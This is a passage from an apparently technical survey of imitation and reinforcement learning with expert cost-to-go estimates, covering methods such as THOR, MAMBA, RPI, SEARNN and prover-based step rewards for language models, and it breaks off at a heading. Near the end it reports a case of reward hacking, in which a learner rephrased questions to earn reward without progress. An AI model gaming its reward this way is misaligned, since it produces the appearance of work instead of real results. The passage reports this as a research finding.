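Sun and colleagues show how a small error in the estimated cost-to-go can lead to a large total cost. Their example works like a road with a free lane and a toll lane. A car pays 1 for every step in the toll lane, and at each step it chooses its lane for the next one. The optimal cost-to-go is 0 from the free lane and 1 from the toll lane, because a car in the toll lane pays once and then leaves. If the estimate is slightly above 0.5 for the free lane and slightly below 0.5 for the toll lane, a learner that looks one step ahead chooses the toll lane every time. With γ = 0.99, its total cost is 99, compared with 0 for the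 optimal policy.

In general, the extra cost can reach 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 198ε for γ = 0.99. The harm comes from errors in opposite directions, since adding the same constant to every estimate changes no decision. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2026) proves that, for tasks that end, the extra cost can similarly come arbitrarily close to 2ε for each step the run is expected to last.

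No policy could have the costs-to-go in this example, because the toll lane costs 1 immediately. The example therefore shows the effect of a bad estimate, not of a weak expert. If V̂ is exactly the expert's cost-to-go, a learner that can take the best action in every state does at least as well as the expert. It can still miss large improvements, as in the LOLS example.

### Shaping the costs

Reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, changes the cost of each step without changing which policy is best. It uses a function Φ of the state, known as the potential, and replaces the cost c(s,a) of a step from s to s′ with

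c′ = c(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the learner adds up the discounted costs of a run, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so the only potential left is that of the first state, which does not depend on the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that in runs of finite length, the potential of every final state must be zero.

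If the potential is the expert's V^e, the expected shaped cost is

c(s,a) + γE[V^e(s′)] − V^e(s) = Q^e(s,a) − V^e(s),

which is the expert's advantage. On the cliff road, with γ = 1, going straight on at the bend originally costs 1 at that step and 1 at each of the next 49. After shaping, it costs 1 + 49 − 0 = 50 at the bend and 1 + 48 − 49 = 0 at the next step, and all later steps also cost 0.

A learner that minimises only the next shaped cost therefore does what AggreVaTe does, while one that minimises the sum of all shaped costs solves the original reinforcement learning problem.

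An expert's action probabilities can contain the same information. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) shows that the logarithm of the expert's probability for an action is exactly a shaped reward. The potential is a "soft" value function, which also rewards randomness. Cloning such an expert well therefore yields shaped costs, even if nobody measured the original ones.

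### Truncated Horizon Policy Search

Truncated Horizon Policy Search (THOR) minimises the shaped cost over the next k steps. Most of the potentials cancel again, so this is the same as minimising

E[c_1 + γc_2 + … + γ^(k−1)c_k + γ^k V̂(s_{k+1})].

The method uses the actual costs of the first k steps and adds the oracle's cost-to-go estimate after that, weighted by only γ^k. Setting k = 1 gives AggreVaTe, and as k grows the method approaches reinforcement learning.

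To bound the loss, let D be the most that the resulting policy can lose compared with an optimal one, from any state. Replacing V̂ with V* changes the k-step cost of either policy by at most γ^kε, so the learner loses at most 2γ^kε over the first k steps. After that it can lose at most D again, discounted by γ^k. So D ≤ 2γ^kε + γ^kD, which gives

D ≤ 2γ^kε/(1 − γ^k).

This argument assumes that one policy minimises the k-step cost from every state. Sun and colleagues suggest that a policy stored as a table can do this, but it can't in their own toll-road example. With k = 2, the cheapest plan is to use the free lane for one step and then the toll lane, because the plan ends before the car pays the toll. The best action in a state therefore depends on whether one or two steps remain.

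The bound does hold for a learner that finishes each k-step plan before making a new one. For a learner that replans at every step, results in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2012) give only 2γ^kε/(1 − γ), which is the best possible bound.

| Bound on the extra cost, γ = 0.99 | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
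| Completes each k-step plan | 198ε | 18.9ε | 3.1ε |
| Plans again at every step | 198ε | 181ε | 121ε |

A version of Scherrer's example shows how replanning can go wrong. A free corridor 50 steps long leads to a state where the estimate wrongly predicts a cost of 1, which is 0.605 when discounted to the entrance. Suppose each step of waiting at the entrance costs slightly less than that. With k = 50, the lowest-cost plan is to wait once and then go in, because it ends just before the wrongly predicted cost. A learner that carries out the whole plan incurs the cost of one wait. A learner that replans at every step waits forever, for a total discounted cost of about 60.5.

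Looking ahead can also help a learner that can't drive as well as the expert. In the two-roads example, the narrow road costs the expert 10, a fall raises the total to 100, and the wide road costs 15. If the learner falls with probability p before the expert's estimate takes over, the narrow road appears to cost 10 + 90p, which is more than 15 once p exceeds 5.6 per cent. If the learner's 30 per cent risk of falling is spread evenly along the road, the wide road looks better once the learner looks about a fifth of the way ahead. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a policy class rich enough to contain the best k-step policy.

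In practice, THOR runs the current policy, shapes the recorded costs and takes a policy gradient step in which each action gets credit or blame only for the next k shaped costs. With k = 1, this is AggreVaTeD.

### Experiments with THOR

Sun and colleagues trained their experts with TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. They recorded runs of each expert, fitted a value function to those runs by bootstrapping, and used only this function to train the learner. The paper presents its results as learning curves averaged over 25 random seeds, without a table of scores.

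| Tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| Acrobot | Values of k above 1 did much better than AggreVaTeD. With runs limited to 200 steps, k = 50 and k = 100 also clearly beat TRPO. |
| Mountain Car (driving an underpowered car up a hill) | AggreVaTeD had a good average score, but the best runs with k = 10 went higher. |
| Single and double pendulum with rare rewards, Swimmer, Hopper | AggreVaTeD learned very little. Good results required k to be about 20 to 30 per cent of the run length. |

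In the second group of continuous-control tasks, shaping also improved on TRPO when k covered the whole run, so the estimate can help even when the learner does not use it to replace later costs. Scores varied less between seeds with THOR. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its shorter sums of costs, which make the gradients less noisy.

### LOKI: imitate first, then reinforce

For the first K rounds, LOKI makes the learner's action probabilities more like the expert's in the states the learner visits, which requires only the expert's actions. It then switches to an ordinary policy gradient on the real costs. Neither phase uses the expert's cost-to-go. The learner's own value function trains during both, so it is ready at the switch.

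The guarantee for imitation covers an average over rounds, so a fixed switching time might fall on a bad round. Cheng and colleagues therefore draw the switching round K at random between N_m and N_M, with the probability of K = n proportional to n^d. Their experiments used d = 3 and set N_m to half of N_M. With N_M = 20, for example, the chance of switching is 19 per cent after 20 rounds and 2.4 per cent after 10, and the average switching time is about 17 rounds.

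"Fast Policy Learning through Imitation and Reinforcement" proves that, if the imitation loss is strongly convex, the expected cost when LOKI switches from imitation to reinforcement learning is at most J(e) + Δ. Part of Δ depends on how well the policy class can represent the expert, and the rest shrinks with longer imitation and a suitable d. After the switch, small and accurate policy gradient steps reduce the cost further. LOKI therefore does almost as well as reinforcement learning that starts from the expert's policy.

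The experiments used five simulated tasks, with experts trained by TRPO runs that were stopped early. A gradient version of DAgger quickly reached the expert's level but did not surpass it. On a two-legged walker, it took about 15 rounds to match an expert that had trained for 100. LOKI learned as fast at first and then did as well as a TRPO run that started from the expert's policy.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, THOR beat the expert on a pendulum and a robot arm, but on Hopper and two walkers it did worse than TRPO, which used no expert. THOR's value estimate had an explained variance above 0.97, but they had fitted it only to the expert's runs. They blame the poor results on its errors in the other states the learner visited. Sun and colleagues had reported good results on Hopper, but with a different simulator and an expert trained to convergence.

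### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start with a short look-ahead and lengthen it during training. Their method, HuRL, takes an estimate h of the optimal cost-to-go and a number λ between 0 and 1. In terms of costs, it replaces the cost of each step and the discount factor with

c̃ = c(s,a) + (1 − λ)γE[h(s′)] and γ̃ = λγ.

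The learner in effect looks ahead a random number of steps. After each step, with probability 1 − λ, the estimate replaces all the remaining costs, so the average look-ahead is 1/(1 − λ) steps. With λ = 0 the learner looks one step ahead, with λ = 0.95 it looks 20 steps ahead on average, and with λ = 1 it solves the original problem.

Simplifying a line in the paper's proof shows that if h is within ε of V*, the best policy for the changed problem loses at most 2(1 − λ)γε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, this is 9.9ε, close to the 9.0ε for completing 20-step plans. Replanning at every step does no harm here, because the chance that the estimate takes over is the same at each step.

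How the estimate ranks the states matters most. In a small example, a random policy's value function was a better guide than that of a short-sighted policy with a higher reward, because it followed the same trend as the optimal value function. When the data cover only some states, it is safer to overestimate costs in the others. If the estimate is pessimistic in a consistent way, its errors matter only in the states that an optimal policy visits.

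The main experiments used soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method that reuses old data. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target without graded reward, and a simple distance formula provided the estimate. SAC struggled with or without ordinary shaping, while HuRL learned the task quickly.

For Hopper, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Swimmer, the estimate h came from runs of policies saved at different stages of training. HuRL learned faster overall, but the gain on HalfCheetah was small, and on Swimmer it may have settled on a worse policy. Shortening the horizon with h set to zero everywhere did not help, so the gains depended on the information in h.

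Ordinary shaping made SAC worse in these tests, whereas it had improved TRPO in THOR's experiments. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan suggest that this is because shaping changes the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and because it doesn't shorten the learner's horizon.

### Choosing the look-ahead

A short look-ahead gives more weight to the errors in V̂, and more data from the learner's own runs can't correct those errors. The sum of costs gets noisier as the look-ahead gets longer. If each step adds independent noise of the same size, an undiscounted sum over 50 steps has 50 times the variance of a single cost, so estimating its average to the same accuracy takes 50 times as many runs.

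The bounds cannot determine the best k, because nobody knows ε in advance. Sun and colleagues tried several values of k and tuned nothing else. For HuRL, the researchers tuned the starting value of λ and its rate of increase for each task and each estimate, then tested the result on 30 new seeds. On Hopper, the best schedule kept λ close to 0.95 throughout, and raising it above 0.98 (an average look-ahead of 50 steps) made performance worse. This tuning takes extra runs, which can use up part of the saving when each run is on a real robot.

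If a learned model of the task predicts the steps before the estimate, those steps contain errors too. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), which studies planning with such a model, uses a bound similar to THOR's, with extra terms for errors in the model and the planning.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training robots with human help, uses the expert's value as a minimum for the learner's estimates. It learns, mainly from successful demonstrations and takeovers, how much reward to expect from human-like actions. It then penalises the learner's critic for rating those actions below this reference, but not for rating them higher, so the human experience does not limit how much the learner can improve. ReF-HIL also predicts rewards over every look-ahead length from one step to a maximum and optimises the average of these predictions, which avoids having to choose a single length.

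On five tasks with a real robot arm, including inserting a plug and unscrewing a bottle cap, ReF-HIL reached 90 per cent success without human help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. Its final success rates ranged from 91.7 to 100 per cent. It learned more efficiently overall than three other methods that use human corrections. These results come from the whole system, which also restricts the policy to actions similar to those a person has taken.

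## Learning from several experts

Many tasks have more than one expert. An engineer who spreads work across a network of computers may have several hand-written rules, each good in some conditions. A self-driving car can learn from a simple controller as well as from human drivers. The learner has no labels showing which expert to trust in which state.

Simple ways of combining experts can fail. Picking one at random at each step does badly if even one of them is bad. Multiplying their action probabilities rules out every action when two deterministic experts disagree. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, by Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, introduced MAMBA, which instead compares the experts' costs-to-go.

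### Three benchmarks

Suppose either of two experts, A and B, can drive a car that must take the coast road, the motorway or the mountain pass. Choosing a road adds no cost, and the table shows each expert's cost-to-go after the choice. A chooses the coast road. B chooses the motorway, although it drives the mountain pass very well.

| Road | Cost if A drives | Cost if B drives | Lower of the two |
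|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Mountain pass | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Motorway | 25 | 18 | 18 |

A learner could aim for any of three benchmarks:

- **The best single expert.** A costs 16 in total and B costs 18, so this benchmark is 16.
- **Switching.** In each state, the policy follows the expert with the lowest cost-to-go. At the start this is A, which leads to the coast road. There B has the lower cost-to-go and takes over, for a total of 12.
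- **One greedy step.** Let f(s) be the lowest cost-to-go of any expert in state s. The policy takes the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and expected f in the next state. It chooses the pass, for a total of 4.

The greedy rule does better because it can take an action that neither expert would choose. AggreVaTe with A as its only expert would take the coast road, since A's cost on the pass is 20. When one expert is the best in every state, switching only copies that expert, so the greedy rule does at least as well in that case too.

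Switching can also beat the greedy rule. In a version of an example by Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, a run consists of three turns. One expert always turns left (L) and the other always turns right (R). The final costs are 5 for LLL, 3 for LRR, 0 for LRL, 2.5 for RLL, 6 for RRR and 10 for any other route. Switching first goes left (5 against 6), then right (3 against 5), then left again (0 against 3), and ends with 0. If one expert finishes the run after the first turn, the lowest cost is 3 after a left turn and 2.5 after a right turn, so the greedy rule goes right and ends with 2.5. Both rules may change experts at every step, although the costs they use assume that one expert will finish the run.

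If the costs-to-go are exact, neither rule can do worse than the best single expert. The performance difference lemma also holds for functions that are not the cost-to-go of any policy, as long as f is zero at the end of the run:

J(π) − E[f(s_1)] = Σ_t E[c(s_t,a_t) + f(s_{t+1}) − f(s_t)].

Let k be the best expert in state s_t, so that f(s_t) = V^k(s_t). If the policy takes k's action, the immediate cost plus the expected V^k of the next state equals V^k(s_t). Since f is never higher than V^k, the term for this step is at most zero. The greedy rule picks the action with the lowest term, so its terms are also at most zero. Both rules therefore have an expected total cost of at most E[f(s_1)].

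E[f(s_1)] can be far below the cost of the best single expert. Suppose expert A costs 10 on dry days and 30 on wet days, expert B costs 30 on dry days and 10 on wet days, and both kinds of day are equally common. Each expert then averages 20, but E[f(s_1)] is 10.

### When switching goes wrong

The guarantee leaves room for very different results, as Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, showed with small examples. Converted to costs, with 100 steps that each cost at most 1, they are:

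- Each of two experts costs at least 98 alone, but switching between them costs 0.
- Only one of three experts earns any reward from the starting state, and that reward is tiny. Switching follows this expert into a dead end and costs almost 100, while the best policy costs 2.
- All the experts have the same cost-to-go at the start. Switching costs 2 or 100, depending on how it breaks the tie.
- An arbitrarily small error in the estimated costs-to-go makes switching follow the wrong expert at the start, which raises its cost from about 2 to 100.

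In the last three examples the best single expert also costs about 100, so the guarantee still holds.

### MAMBA

MAMBA aims for the greedy benchmark without knowing the costs-to-go in advance. A separate network for each expert k learns a prediction V̂^k of its cost-to-go. Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner starts a run. At a random step, a randomly chosen expert takes over and finishes it.
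2. The costs of the expert's part of the run update that expert's network.
3. The learner completes another run by itself.
4. For every step of this second run, the algorithm calculates δ_t = c_t + f̂(s_{t+1}) − f̂(s_t), where f̂ is the lowest of the predictions V̂^k.
5. The learner takes a policy gradient step, using Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + … as the advantage of its action at step t.

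With λ = 0 and a single expert, this is AggreVaTeD. In the example with three roads, f is 16 at the start, so the advantages are −4 for the coast road, −12 for the pass and 2 for the motorway. With λ = 1, all the predictions except the first cancel, which leaves an ordinary policy gradient with f̂ as its baseline. Intermediate values of λ set how far ahead the method looks, as in the single-expert methods, and λ = 0.9 corresponds to an average of ten steps. As in the two-roads example, a longer look-ahead helps if the learner can't drive the pass as well as B.

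The guarantee for the best of the N policies is

E[min_n J(π_n)] ≤ E[f(s_1)] − Δ + ε_Π + O(β + √(ν/N)).

Δ is the improvement the greedy rule would make on f in the states the learner visits, and it is never negative. ε_Π measures how far the best policy in Π falls short of the greedy rule in those states. It can be negative when λ is above 0, because looking further ahead may beat the greedy rule. β and ν are the bias and variance of the gradient estimates. In the example with three roads, f(s_1) is 16 and Δ is at least 12, so the first two terms come to at most 4.

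More data reduces the effect of the variance, but β does not shrink with N. Roll-outs alone can give unbiased estimates for a single expert, but when there are several, nobody knows in advance which is best in a given state, so the learner has to rely on predictions for all of them. Taking the minimum of these predictions also favours those that are too low. If eight experts all have a true cost-to-go of 10 and their predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest prediction averages about 8.6.

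Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal tested MAMBA with partly trained networks as experts. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Best expert | Worst expert |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 87 | 9 |
| Double inverted pendulum | 4,244 | 2,440 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,726 | 1,395 |
| Ant | 1,051 | 776 |

With λ = 0.9, MAMBA outperformed both a policy gradient method and AggreVaTeD with the best expert on all four tasks. On HalfCheetah and Ant, however, the imitation methods had an advantage over the policy gradient method because they started from a cloned expert. The paper shows the learners' results only as curves of the best policy so far, with medians over eight random seeds.

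Adding weaker experts often helped, but less so on HalfCheetah and Ant. When the experts on the first two tasks started out better, adding too many slowed learning because the learner had to use its runs to learn more value functions. The expert with the highest score was not always the best one to learn from. With the CartPole experts in random order, MAMBA with one expert learned more slowly than the policy gradient method, but with several it learned much faster.

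### MAPS: choosing which expert to run

MAMBA gives bad experts as many roll-outs as good ones. *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) develops it into MAPS, which instead runs the expert that could plausibly have the lowest cost. In each state s, MAPS picks the expert k with the lowest V̂^k(s) − σ_k(s), where σ_k(s) is the uncertainty of the predicted cost V̂^k(s). If the predictions are 20 ± 2 for one expert and 22 ± 6 for another, the differences are 18 and 16, so the second expert finishes the run.

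If there are few enough states to count visits, the uncertainty is √(2T² log(2/δ)/N_k(s)), where N_k(s) is the number of roll-outs of expert k from state s. For T = 100 and δ = 0.05, the uncertainty is still about 27 after 100 roll-outs from the same state. In continuous tasks, MAPS trains several networks per expert and uses the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty.

Let Δ_i be the difference in cost-to-go between expert i and the best expert in a state (for the best expert itself, the difference from the second best). Liu and colleagues prove that MAPS can identify the best of K experts there after a number of visits of order

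K + Σ_i (T²/Δ_i²) log(K/δ).

Their proof supports a bound of K(T²/Δ_min²) log(K/δ) for MAMBA's random choice, where Δ_min is the smallest difference. This is tighter than the bound they state, which is K times the sum and suggests that MAPS is up to K times faster. Under the tighter bound, the two methods need about the same number of visits if all the differences are equal. If one of eight experts differs from the best by 1 and the other six differ by 10, MAPS needs about a quarter as many visits as MAMBA.

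A second version, MAPS-SE, also chooses when to hand control to an expert. The learner keeps control until it reaches a state where the uncertainty about the most promising expert exceeds a threshold. An expert never takes over if the threshold is too high, and takes over almost at once if it is too low.

The experiments used four simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with three experts each. MAPS beat MAMBA, PPO (a reinforcement learning method) and the best expert on Cheetah-run, Cartpole-swingup and Pendulum-swingup, but not on Walker-walk. These results also appear only as curves of the best score so far. MAPS soon ran the good expert most often, while MAMBA kept running all three about equally. MAPS-SE improved on MAPS on Cheetah-run, but its threshold needed careful tuning.

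These experts were saved at different stages of training, and the later ones were generally better. The tests therefore mainly show that MAPS can find the best expert overall, which is easier than working out which expert is best in each state.

### Robust Policy Improvement

MAMBA and MAPS keep comparing the learner with the experts even after it has surpassed them. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* introduced Robust Policy Improvement (RPI), which adds the current learner to the set of experts. The baseline in each state is then the lowest predicted cost-to-go of any expert or the learner. Early in training, the lowest prediction is usually an expert's, so the learner imitates. Once the learner's predicted cost-to-go is lowest in every state, the update becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, as it is when there are no experts.

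RPI decides who finishes a run by comparing optimistic values for the experts with a pessimistic value for the learner. In the earlier example, if the learner's prediction is 15 ± 2, its pessimistic value is 17, so the second expert, at 16, still finishes the run. When the learner's uncertainty falls to 0.5, its pessimistic value is 15.5, and the learner finishes the run itself.

RPI also ignores the experts' predictions if the uncertainty of the lowest prediction exceeds a threshold Γ, and uses the learner's own predicted cost-to-go as the baseline instead. The table shows scores after 100 rounds, out of 1,000.

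| Task | Γ = 0 | Γ = 0.5 | Γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run | 252.7 | 291.2 | 53.4 |
| Walker-walk | 328.7 | 402.2 | 31.8 |
| Pendulum-swingup | 34.2 | 38.0 | 54.3 |
| Cartpole-swingup | 445.7 | 670.4 | 301.7 |

With Γ = 0, the baseline is almost always the learner's own prediction, so the update is reinforcement learning. The difference between the first two columns is therefore a rough measure of what the experts' values add, which ranges from 11 per cent on the pendulum to 50 per cent on Cartpole. With Γ = 3, the learner relies on uncertain predictions and does much worse on every task except the pendulum. This may be because the pendulum task gives a reward only when the pole is almost upright, so even unreliable guidance helps.

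The main experiments covered these four tasks and four robot-arm tasks, such as closing a window and pressing a button. The baselines were PPO, MAMBA, MAPS, a version of LOKI for several experts, and MAMBA with λ = 0. RPI scored highest on all eight tasks. In further tests, however, MAPS beat it on the pendulum when given about twice as much data, and RPI did not score highest at pressing a button when rewards were frequent. In most tasks with frequent rewards, PPO overtook the pure imitation methods later in training.

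On Cartpole, RPI scored 645 with three experts and less than 600 with any one of them alone. On Cheetah-run, a mediocre expert helped more than a nearly optimal one, probably because the nearly optimal expert's runs contained few of the bad states that a learner visits early in training.

### Max-value ensembles

Hussing and colleagues returned to the switching benchmark. Their algorithm, MaxIteration, builds a switching policy one step at a time. It estimates every expert's cost-to-go in the starting states and chooses an expert for each state. It then runs this policy for one step and repeats the process in the states it reaches, until the end of the task.

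With K experts, this takes about TK regressions, or 400 for four experts and 100 steps. If each regression has a mean squared error of order ε³/(KT⁴), the resulting policy costs at most O(ε) more than the best single expert. For ε = 1, when total costs can be as high as 100, the required error is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, ignoring constants. This is very small, but the theorem assumes only that regression can learn each expert's cost-to-go, while MAMBA also needs a policy class that can come close to the greedy rule. MaxIteration's final policy still calls the experts at every step, so it can't replace an expert that is slow or that reads the correct answers.

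The experiments used a simulated robot arm, with experts trained for related tasks. For example, one expert could put a box in a bin, another could push a plate, and the new task was to push the box. A simplified version of MaxIteration did at least as well as the better expert every time and sometimes solved tasks that neither could. It also improved scores more than fine-tuning the better expert with the same number of runs, although the researchers expect fine-tuning to do better with much more data. They could not get MAPS to work on these tasks. On DeepMind Control tasks, where one expert was best everywhere, MaxIteration only matched that expert.

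### The cost of more experts

All these methods need a cost-to-go estimate for every expert in the states the learner visits. With four experts, trying every action therefore takes four times as many roll-outs as with one. Learned predictions reduce this work, but each expert still has to provide training data. In MAMBA's HalfCheetah experiment, each expert completed 512 runs before the main training began, or 2,048 runs for four experts. Half of all later runs went to updating the experts' value functions. On CartPole that was four runs per round, so with eight experts, each got a new run only every other round on average.

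Some recent work avoids these queries by using recorded demonstrations. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimates each demonstrator's overall skill and the probability that each recorded action is optimal. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good and bad behaviour in different proportions, which would not fit experts A and B, since they do well on different roads. In combinatorial optimisation, such as planning delivery routes, most imitation methods still use a single expert, according to the review *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026). One exception trains first on a computationally demanding expert and then adds data from a simpler one. Another, MEGA-DAgger, extends DAgger to several imperfect experts.

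## Text generation and language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single character. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the horizon T is the number of tokens in the answer. The cost is usually computed only at the end, for example when a program compares a translation with a human one or checks the answer to a maths problem.

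In text generation, restoring an earlier state is easy because it only requires copying the text up to that point. The difficulty is the number of possible actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, trying every token at every position of a 1,000-token answer would take 50 million roll-outs. Methods for text therefore have to choose which tokens to test, as well as which model finishes the text.

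### SEARNN

*SEARNN* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2017) applied roll-outs to recurrent neural networks, then a standard choice for translation. Developers usually trained these networks by maximum likelihood, which is behaviour cloning with the log loss.

SEARNN follows the LOLS scheme, uses the test error measure as the cost, and takes one gradient step per small batch of examples. The costs are fixed during that step, so the error measure doesn't have to be differentiable.

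Leblond and colleagues tried many losses, and two worked best. The log loss treats the token with the lowest cost as the correct one. The KL loss turns the whole list of costs into target probabilities,

P(a) ∝ exp(−αc(a)),

and moves the network's probabilities towards them. With α = 1 and costs of 0, 1 and 5 for three tokens, the targets are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. This is AggreVaTeD's exponentiated update, starting from equal probabilities.

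The table shows error rates in percent for roll-in with the learner and roll-out with a mixture of the learner and the correct text.

| Task | Maximum likelihood | SEARNN, log loss | SEARNN, KL loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten words | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Correcting text with 30 per cent of characters replaced | 19.3 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| Correcting text with 50 per cent of characters replaced | 41.9 | 37.1 | 38.1 |

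For handwriting, the expert's costs contain no more information than ordinary labels, so the gain must come from the learner's own roll-ins and roll-outs or, with the KL loss, from the softer targets. On the two spelling tasks, rolling in with the correct text gave error rates of 19.5 and 43.2, slightly worse than maximum likelihood.

Testing every token takes up to 430 roll-outs for a ten-character text in the spelling task. Leblond and colleagues found that testing only five tokens per position, always including the correct one, kept most of the improvement and ran about five times as fast. The loss then compares only the tested tokens with each other, so the update has little effect on the others.

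Testing only 25 words per position made German-to-English translation feasible for SEARNN. A 20-word sentence then needs 500 roll-outs, whereas testing all 22,822 words in the English vocabulary would need about 456,000. SEARNN raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from the baseline's 24.8 to 26.8. When both methods used dropout, a standard protection against overfitting, the score rose from 27.4 to 28.2.

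Rolling in with the learner did poorly in translation, so these scores come from rolling in with the correct text. Leblond and colleagues suggest that their heuristic expert may not provide useful costs after a bad start. Optimal Completion Distillation does not have this problem, but its exact calculation works only for edit distance.

### A guide model that finishes the learner's text

*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* uses a second language model, called the guide, as the expert. In the 2023 experiments, the guide was a model produced by supervised training, and the learner started from the same model, so the guide had no extra knowledge. AggreVaTeD can still improve on such a guide by finding tokens that lead to a better result than the guide's own choice.

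The methods differ in who starts the text and who finishes it:

| Method | Who starts | Who finishes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learner | Learner |
| PPO++ | Guide with probability β, otherwise learner | Learner |
| AggreVaTeD | Guide with probability β, otherwise learner | Guide |
| D²LOLS | As in AggreVaTeD, later as in PPO++ | Guide, later learner |

PPO++ builds on Kakade and Langford's advice to start from states that a good policy would visit. Its guarantee limits how far the learner can fall short of an optimal policy. The bound is proportional to the highest ratio, over all partial texts, between the optimal policy's probability of reaching a text and the guide's, which can be very large. If the guide is 1,000 times less likely than the optimal policy to write some useful opening, the bound is at least 1,000 times looser than it would be for a guide that matches the optimal policy.

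D²LOLS avoids the mixed costs that cause the gap in the LOLS guarantee. The example below, in which negative advantages are good, shows how averaging a token's two advantages can mislead.

| Token | Advantage if the guide finishes | Advantage if the learner finishes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | 4 | −1 |
| B | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| C | −2 | −2 | −2 |

LOLS picks C, although A is much better if the guide finishes and B is much better if the learner does.

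According to the paper, the final policy from D²LOLS is at least as good as the guide, and changing single tokens can't improve it much. This guarantee requires a policy gradient method that improves the policy at every step, and PPO only approximates such a method.

The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, the second to write a sentence containing given words, and the third to summarise online posts. The experiments used GPT-2, T5-base and GPT-J, all small or old models by current standards. For the summaries, another language model judged how often the output was better than a reference summary that people had preferred.

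| Training | Reviews, sentiment score | Sentences, SPICE score | Summaries, wins in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.55 | 31.73 | 44.3 |
| PPO | 0.97 | 32.61 | 54.3 |
| PPO++ | 0.97 | 32.75 | 55.0 |
| AggreVaTeD | 0.95 | 32.44 | 49.0 |
| LOLS | 0.93 | 32.80 | not reported |
| D²LOLS | 0.97 | 32.83 | not reported |

These scores are weak evidence against mixing. On the sentence task, D²LOLS beat LOLS by 0.03, while the LOLS score had a standard deviation of 0.20 over three runs. LOLS did worse and varied more on the reviews. AggreVaTeD outperformed supervised training but not PPO, which is unsurprising when the costs come from a mediocre guide. The summarization results come from a single run of each method.

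### Step-level rewards from a prover

In maths problems, the final answer shows whether a solution succeeded but not which steps helped. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) rewards each step using a second model, the prover μ. The reward for step a in state s is how much the step changes the prover's chance of reaching the right answer.

If a wrong answer has a cost of 1 and a right answer has a cost of 0, the prover's cost-to-go is its chance of failing. The step's reward is then the prover's advantage, Q^μ(s,a) − V^μ(s), with the sign reversed. The prover is therefore a cost-to-go oracle in the same sense as AggreVaTe's expert. Setlur and colleagues note the resemblance, but they add the prover's advantage, multiplied by a weight α, to the learner's own chance of success because they want the learner to do more than match the prover.

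How much the prover reveals depends on its strength. Suppose the learner might write either a useful step or a mistaken one:

| Prover | Chance of success after the useful step | After the mistake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Intermediate | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Very weak | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The very strong prover corrects the mistake itself, and the very weak one fails either way, so the mistake barely changes either prover's success rate. Each roll-out can only succeed or fail, so measuring such a small difference takes many roll-outs. Estimating the difference with a standard error half its size takes about 20 roll-outs after each step with the intermediate prover, and about 1,180 with either of the other two. Increasing α would magnify the small difference but also the noise.

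An expert that recovers easily from mistakes is ideal for DAgger, but its costs-to-go barely distinguish one step from another, as in the first round of Daumé's unsupervised parser.

One convenient intermediate prover lets the learner make K attempts and keeps a correct one if there is any. If the learner's chance of success in one attempt is p, this "Best-of-K" prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose p is 0.3 after one step and 0.1 after another, a difference of 0.2. With K = 4, the prover's chances are 0.76 and 0.34, and the difference grows to 0.42. With K = 32, they are almost 1 and 0.97, and the difference shrinks to 0.03. When Setlur and colleagues used these provers to guide a 2-billion-parameter model's search for solutions, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32.

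A large difference is not enough if the prover and the learner succeed after different steps. *Rewarding Progress* proves a lower bound on the learner's improvement. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the learner's possible steps and falls when the prover and the learner rank those steps in opposite ways. The expert in the two-roads example lowers the bound because it prefers the narrow road, while the learner does better on the wide one.

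Setlur and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used sampled roll-outs to train a network to predict the prover's advantages, so that reinforcement learning didn't need new roll-outs for every step. Accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher than with rewards for final answers alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the 9-billion-parameter learner.

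Rewarding the strong prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, failed badly. The learner ended up only rephrasing the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so every such step earns a high reward without making progress.

### On-policy distillation

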